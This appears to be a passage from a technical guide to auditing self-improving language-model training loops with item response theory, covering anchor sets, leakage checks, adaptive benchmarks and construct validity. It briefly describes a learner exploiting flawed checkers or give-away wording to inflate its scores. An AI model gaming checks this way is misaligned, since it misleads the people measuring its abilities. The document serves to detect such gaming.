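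An outside audit can be small. If the designer verifies the answers to 200 randomly chosen training tasks each round, they can estimate the share of correct pseudo-labels with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. They can use the same sample to estimate the share of valid questions and the gap between agreement and accuracy. They should draw the sample from tasks that passed the filter, because the learner trains on those.

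### What to do after an alarm

The cheapest response should come first, and the designer can reserve the others for faults that it can't fix.

1. Reject a new training task if its program fails, if most validity judgments go against it, or if it repeats another task in the batch. Withhold the generator's reward too, or it will keep writing such tasks. A poor slope or fit alone should send a task to the audit, unless the batch is so large that the loop can afford to discard sound tasks.

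2. Repair faults in anchors and in the checker, which affect every later measurement. If the checker was wrong, the designer can mark the saved answers again without new rollouts. A reworded anchor counts as a new task and needs a new difficulty estimate.

3. Recalibrate if several anchors have shifted or favour the learner. Restore the original prompt, settings and checker first if frozen checkpoints show that the measurement has changed. Then leave the affected anchors out of the link between calibrations and fit the model again.

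4. Stop training if the audit shows that agreement is rising while accuracy isn't, or that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels has dropped by ten points or more. With 200 audited tasks per round, a drop of that size is at least twice its standard error. Return to the last checkpoint from before the change, and resume only with a stricter admission check or a better source of answers.

In Huang and colleagues' original test of R-Zero, pseudo-label accuracy fell ten points between the first round and the second. The ten-point rule would have stopped the loop there, one round before the benchmark scores peaked in Li and colleagues' longer run.

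## Measuring what the system has learned

An accurate answer key lets a designer count the tasks the learner solves, but that count doesn't show whether the learner has improved at anything beyond the kind of task its own system generates. Outsiders also have little reason to trust a test that the designer could have chosen after seeing the results. The designer can address both problems by including tasks from other sources and fixing the test before training starts.

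### An audit that outsiders can repeat

The set sizes below are starting points.

1. Before training, have the untrained generator write 400 tasks, and split them at random into 200 working anchors and 200 reserve anchors. Add 200 outside anchors, written by people or programs with no connection to the system. Have someone check all the answers.

2. Publish a cryptographic hash of each set, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Keep all three sets out of the training data and the generator's prompts. Leave the reserve unused until the audit, because a designer who keeps testing on the working anchors may pick a checkpoint that was merely lucky on them.

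3. Fix the prompt, temperature, length limit, number of rollouts and checker, and decide which checkpoints to save.

4. After training, test all the saved checkpoints together under those settings, including the untrained learner. A software update between tests then can't look like learning.

5. Report the gain in logits separately for each set, with a 95% interval and the raw pass rates.

The designer should also name the main comparison in advance, because making several comparisons across a series of checkpoints raises the risk of a false ordering. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) calculates that ranking five equally able models by testing each neighbouring pair at the 5% level gives about an 18% chance of at least one false ordering.

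The outside anchors should be about as hard for the untrained learner as the self-written ones. Human ratings are only loosely related to how hard a task is for a model, as Kordi and colleagues also found, so they can't be used to match the two sets. A trial run with the untrained learner works better, as long as the designer measures the starting pass rate again with fresh rollouts.

One possible source is ProofGrid, a set of tasks built from problems in abstract logic and presented in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026). Models write, check and complete proofs, and a program marks the results. The tasks range from basic exercises to some that none of the tested models solved. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, although their MATH-500 scores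 were within four points of each other.

### Records to publish

An outsider needs enough material to recompute the gain and to try other analyses:

- the exact text of every task, with its answer, author, date and version;
- the response table, with one row per attempt, including timeouts and unreadable answers, and the full text of each answer so that others can mark it again;
- the checker's code and version, the prompt, the sampling settings and a hash of each checkpoint's weights;
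- the fitted model, including its formula, priors, software version, panel members and the rule that sets the zero point;
- every excluded task or response, with the reason, the date of the decision and the gain without that exclusion.

Small omissions from published data can limit later work. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, reanalysed a published table of answers from 12 models, but the file didn't include the models' names, so the results identify them only by number. Several older models had also disappeared from public leaderboards, which ruled out repeating the original study's comparison with human preferences. A shared format would help, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites one candidate, Every Eval Ever, a common schema and public repository for evaluation results.

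### When self-written and outside anchors disagree

Suppose the learner's pass rate rises from 0.30 to 0.70 on the working anchors and from 0.30 to 0.40 on the outside anchors. (The figures are invented.) If the tasks within each set are equally difficult, the gains are

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1.69, \qquad \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = 0.44,$$

a difference of 1.25 logits. With 200 tasks per set, eight rollouts per task and gains that vary between tasks with a standard deviation of one logit, each gain has a standard error of about 0.10. The difference has a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.54, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That interval leaves out variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

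The designer should first check that a logit represents the same change in ability in both sets. In the two-parameter model, the change in logits equals discrimination times the change in ability. If the outside tasks had only 0.26 times the discrimination of the self-written ones, a single gain in ability would produce both results. The designer can test for this with the panel, because two unrelated models one logit apart on the self-written tasks would then be only about a quarter of a logit apart on the outside tasks. Fitting a separate difficulty for each task guards against differences in the spread of difficulty between the sets.

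If the scales match, three explanations remain:

- Narrow learning means that the learner really did improve, but mainly on the kinds of task its generator writes. R-Zero's repetitive later questions would encourage this.
- Leakage means that the working anchors, or close copies of them, got into the training data.
- A shared flaw is a fault in many self-written tasks that the first check missed, such as wording that gives away the answer or a checker that accepts wrong answers. The learner may have learned to exploit it.

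The reserve anchors can separate these explanations. The same generator wrote them at the same time as the other anchors, but no one has used them. An independent reviewer repairs a copy of each reserve task, correcting the answer, wording or checker without changing the underlying problem. The untrained and final checkpoints then attempt both versions. The table gives the expected gain in logits for each explanation if it alone applies.

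| Test set | Narrow learning | Leakage | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working anchors | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Reserve, as written | 1.69 | 0.44 | 1.69 |
| Reserve, repaired | 1.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Outside anchors | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A mixture of causes would give values in between. Leakage and narrow learning can also be hard to tell apart, because a generator that keeps writing the same exercise will eventually write near-copies of its own anchors, including those in the reserve. The designer can search the training tasks for these copies and report the gain separately for anchors with and without a close match. The designer can also check for leakage by testing for differential item functioning against unrelated models.

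Pooling all 400 working and outside tasks gives an average gain of about one logit, which is wrong for both sets and would change with the proportion of outside tasks.

### Fluid Benchmarking

An audit at the end of training can use every anchor, but a designer may want a shorter test for frequent checks during training. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* and tried it on pretraining checkpoints from six language models.

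They first fitted a two-parameter item response model to each of six benchmarks, using public results from 102 other pretrained models. To test a checkpoint, their program estimates its ability, asks the question that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. Early checkpoints therefore receive easier questions than later ones. The item parameters stay fixed throughout.

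To measure validity, Hofmann and colleagues took pairs of benchmarks that target the same capability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU, and checked whether a model's results on one predicted its rank by accuracy on the other. They measured variance by adding up the absolute changes in score between successive checkpoints and dividing by the net change over the run, so a score that only rises gets a value of about 1. Lower is better for both measures.

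| Method | Rank distance, 100 questions | Rank distance, 500 questions | Variation, 100 questions | Variation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 16.9 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| IRT ability from random questions | 10.6 | 8.4 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in validity came from scoring with IRT, and most of the reduction in variance came from choosing questions adaptively. With 500 questions, adaptive choice hardly affected validity. The method also avoided faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A 100-question test on MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

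The variance figures may be unreliable. The figure for accuracy on the full benchmarks was 23.8, worse than for accuracy on 500 random questions, although using more questions should reduce noise. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change, so a run that barely improves can get a very large value and dominate the average.

Adaptive selection doesn't always help. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applied it to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively selected questions out of 5,694 gave a ranking of held-out models that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection had reached a correlation of only 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached 0.90 with about 556. Part of the reason may be that SafetyBench's 11,435 questions were calibrated on only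 19 models.

A panel of ten is too small to estimate discrimination well enough to copy the method exactly, but a training loop can still choose anchors by Rasch difficulty for quick checks between audits. In the audit, every checkpoint should attempt every anchor so an outsider can compare raw pass rates without relying on the fitted parameters.

### Uncertainty in fitted benchmarks

Most IRT studies of benchmarks report a single best estimate for each ability and difficulty. Mandujano Reyes added uncertainty estimates to PSN-IRT, a neural network that estimates a four-parameter IRT model. The fourth parameter is a maximum pass rate, which can be below 1. The method keeps the trained network and places a normal distribution around the weights in its last layer. On 12 models and 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks, it separated only two of the 66 pairs of models with 95% confidence.

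The wide intervals probably come largely from the approximation and from uncertainty in the network's weights, rather than from the benchmarks. With so many questions, the sampling error in a model's overall accuracy is well under one percentage point, so models that differ by several points should be easy to separate.

The calibration tests are more useful for a training loop. When Mandujano Reyes let both discrimination and difficulty vary, the predicted pass rates missed the observed ones by 18 to 26 percentage points on average. Holding discrimination fixed reduced the error to about 8 points. Choosing questions by their estimated information worked less well than choosing them at random. The 1,000 questions with the highest estimates reproduced the full ability ranking with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.91 after allowing for uncertainty in difficulty, while random sets of the same size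 averaged 0.99. The full ranking came from the same fitted model, which makes it easy for any large set to reproduce. Even so, the results don't support choosing anchors by information estimated from a small panel.

A bootstrap is simpler for the audit. The designer draws 200 anchors at random from the set, allowing repeats, redraws the rollouts for each, refits the difficulties and recalculates the gain. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains forms the interval. Both checkpoints attempt the same anchors, so errors in the difficulties partly cancel, and the gain is more certain than either ability alone.

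### Adaptive tests with partial credit

Some tasks have more than two outcomes. A program may pass seven of ten unit tests, for example, or a judge may give an essay a score out of five. Balkır and colleagues extended adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1 by replacing the pass-or-fail distribution with a normal one. Its mean is the Rasch probability $\mu$, and its variance is

$$k\,\mu(1-\mu),$$

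where $k$ measures how noisy the scores are. With $k = 1$ the variance is the same as for passes and failures. With $k = 0.25$, one score carries as much information about ability as four pass-or-fail results.

Their program ranks several models at once. It stops testing a pair when it is 95% confident of their order, and reports a tie if the budget runs out first. They tested it on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method with 21 models, holding out four at a time. With 2% of the questions, its rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the full rankings, compared with 0.62 for random questions and 0.71 for a fixed set of the most discriminating ones. When the program ordered a pair, it was right 99% of the time, but it declared ties for 51% of pairs, compared with 26% in the full data.

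The savings don't include the work of calibration, which reduces the total work only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A project that audits ten checkpoints would do less work by running all the tasks. The response model could still be useful there, since it keeps the partial credit that is lost when results are scored as pass or fail.

### One number can hide several skills

Hofmann and colleagues found that using a single ability scale for several benchmarks can mislead. The model Amber-6.7B becomes less truthful during pretraining, and its score on the TruthfulQA benchmark falls. But when they fitted one scale across all six benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave more weight to questions that followed the general trend. They therefore gave each benchmark its own scale.

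Multidimensional IRT models several abilities and weights them by each task's loadings. FADE uses it to track a learner, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to benchmarks. Suppose the self-written anchors in the worked example load 0.9 on algebra and 0.1 on geometry, and the outside anchors load 0.2 and 0.8. A gain of 1.87 logits in algebra and 0.08 in geometry would then produce the observed gains of 1.69 on the self-written anchors and 0.44 on the outside anchors. This learning is narrow, but the model shows that it was mostly in algebra.

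An exploratory model estimates the loadings from the responses. Rotating the abilities and loadings together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the axes are arbitrary and the analyst has to decide afterwards what each "skill" means. With a confirmatory model, the analyst specifies in advance which tasks depend on which skills, and the data can then contradict those assumptions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) chooses a confirmatory model for this reason, with loadings based on the benchmark designers' categories. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses both kinds to test whether one ability is enough to describe results on HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

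Some evidence supports keeping one ability, but it concerns differences between models rather than changes in a single learner. Hardy and colleagues suggest that language models may vary along fewer dimensions than people do, because they all learn by predicting internet text. Hofmann and colleagues tried two to five abilities within each benchmark and found no consistent improvement in fit. Yet even when a panel varies mainly along one dimension, with larger models better at everything, a single learner that practises algebra can change in a way that doesn't match any of the differences between the panel's models.

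A panel of ten is too small to estimate many loadings, so the practical choice is to label the anchors by skill before training and fit a separate Rasch scale to each group. Each group needs enough anchors to give a useful interval. Under the earlier assumptions, fifty anchors with eight rollouts each give a standard error of about 0.2 logits.

Another advantage of the Rasch model for a public audit is that equal scores always give equal abilities when everyone attempts the same tasks equally often. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that IRT in general can give two models with equal accuracy different abilities if their mistakes fall on tasks with different discrimination.

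### Parameters that depend on the panel

A task's estimated difficulty depends on the models that attempted it. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating their fitted parameters as properties of the questions themselves, and another panel of models might order the anchors differently. The scale can still be useful. When Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, which hadn't contributed to their difficulty estimates, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest. Wang and colleagues' ability estimates also barely changed when they left out any one panel member.

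Both studies calibrated on large or fairly varied sets of models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses 12 models, ranging from 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, and checks the result by leaving out one model at a time. An audit can repeat this check on the gain. If dropping one model from the panel changes the gain by more than its standard error, the designer should report the range of gains. The raw pass rates provide another check, which doesn't depend on the panel.

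### Learners that outgrow their anchors

A learner that passes nearly all its anchors needs harder ones, but difficulty estimates for very hard tasks can be unreliable. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions no calibration model answered all receive roughly the same maximum difficulty, even though a stronger model can solve some of them and not others.

Wang and colleagues' results show how unreliable estimates can be outside the panel's range. For models within the range, ability estimates from a short adaptive test differed from those from the full set of anchors by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average. For models outside it, the average difference was 0.38 to 0.74 logits in three of the four categories. On refusing harmful requests, the strongest panel member had an ability of 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B's estimate was 4.91 on the short test and 3.60 on the full set. With 47 more tasks near its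 level, the estimate was 3.28.

The designer should therefore renew the anchors while the old and new sets still overlap. Suppose a checkpoint passes 80% of the old anchors and 30% of the new ones. The new set is then

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = 2.23 \text{ logits}$$

harder. If a later checkpoint passes 60% of the new anchors, it has gained 1.25 logits since the renewal. It should also pass about 93% of the old anchors. A much lower rate would mean that the link is wrong, or that the learner has forgotten some of the easier material. (The arithmetic again treats each set as equally difficult throughout.)

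The whole panel should attempt both the old and new anchors, and the designer should hold the old difficulties fixed while estimating the new ones. The new anchors should come from outside sources and the saved, untrained generator, because the current generator may already be writing tasks that suit the learner. If the untrained generator can't write hard enough tasks, the harder anchors have to come from outside sources. Each renewal needs its own hash, reserve and record of exclusions.

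Large testing programmes automate this. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* describes a system for the Duolingo English Test that fits each quarter separately and links the quarters through shared items, or anchors. The system drops the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors and refits the link, up to five times. Over four quarters, its item locations correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data. A training loop has far fewer responses, so it can refit the model to all of them. It should avoid dropping anchors automatically, because this could hide a leak that affected a tenth of them.

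### Good fit and the intended ability

A good fit to the Rasch model doesn't establish construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A set of trick questions intended to test mathematics can fit perfectly, but the fit would show only that some of the tested models are consistently better at the tricks.

One kind of evidence is agreement between different tests of the same ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that abilities estimated on most pairs of pretraining benchmarks agree closely. But Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows why such agreement can be misleading. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so the main ability a standard factor model extracts from benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size. Kearns's alternative model, which includes size explicitly,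 fitted leaderboard results better than the factor model and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws.

Two benchmarks can rank a panel of models identically because larger models do better on both, even when practice on one doesn't improve performance on the other. Correlations across the panel therefore can't replace outside anchors. The learner's improvement on independent tests of the same skill is the useful evidence, because its size doesn't change during training and so can't explain the gain.

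The audit also needs some tasks that the training shouldn't affect. If a learner that practised algebra improves just as much on history questions, the gain may come from learning to state its final answer in the required format or to use its full length allowance. A designer can estimate that effect by training a copy of the base model only on answer format and testing it on the same anchor tasks.

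### Which claims the audit supports

Each claim about the system needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The learner solves more of these tasks than before | Frozen anchors and fixed settings |
| It learned something beyond its own curriculum | A gain on outside anchors, beyond any gain from format alone |
| The generator's tasks became harder | A fixed panel that attempts tasks from early and late rounds |
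| IRT improved the curriculum | Control runs that use raw pass rates, with equal computation and several random seeds |

The last claim is the easiest to make by mistake, because a successful run that used IRT might have succeeded without it.

Even a complete audit can't show how well the learner will do on work that differs from the anchors. It also can't show that the learner lacks an ability, since a different prompt or a longer time limit might reveal it. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so no result can show that a learner has become "twice as able".

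Before any tests on the reserve, the designer in the worked example could report that one training run raised the learner's ability by 1.69 logits on the system's own tasks (95% interval 1.49 to 1.90) and by 0.44 logits on outside tasks (0.24 to 0.64), and that the reason for the difference was still unknown.
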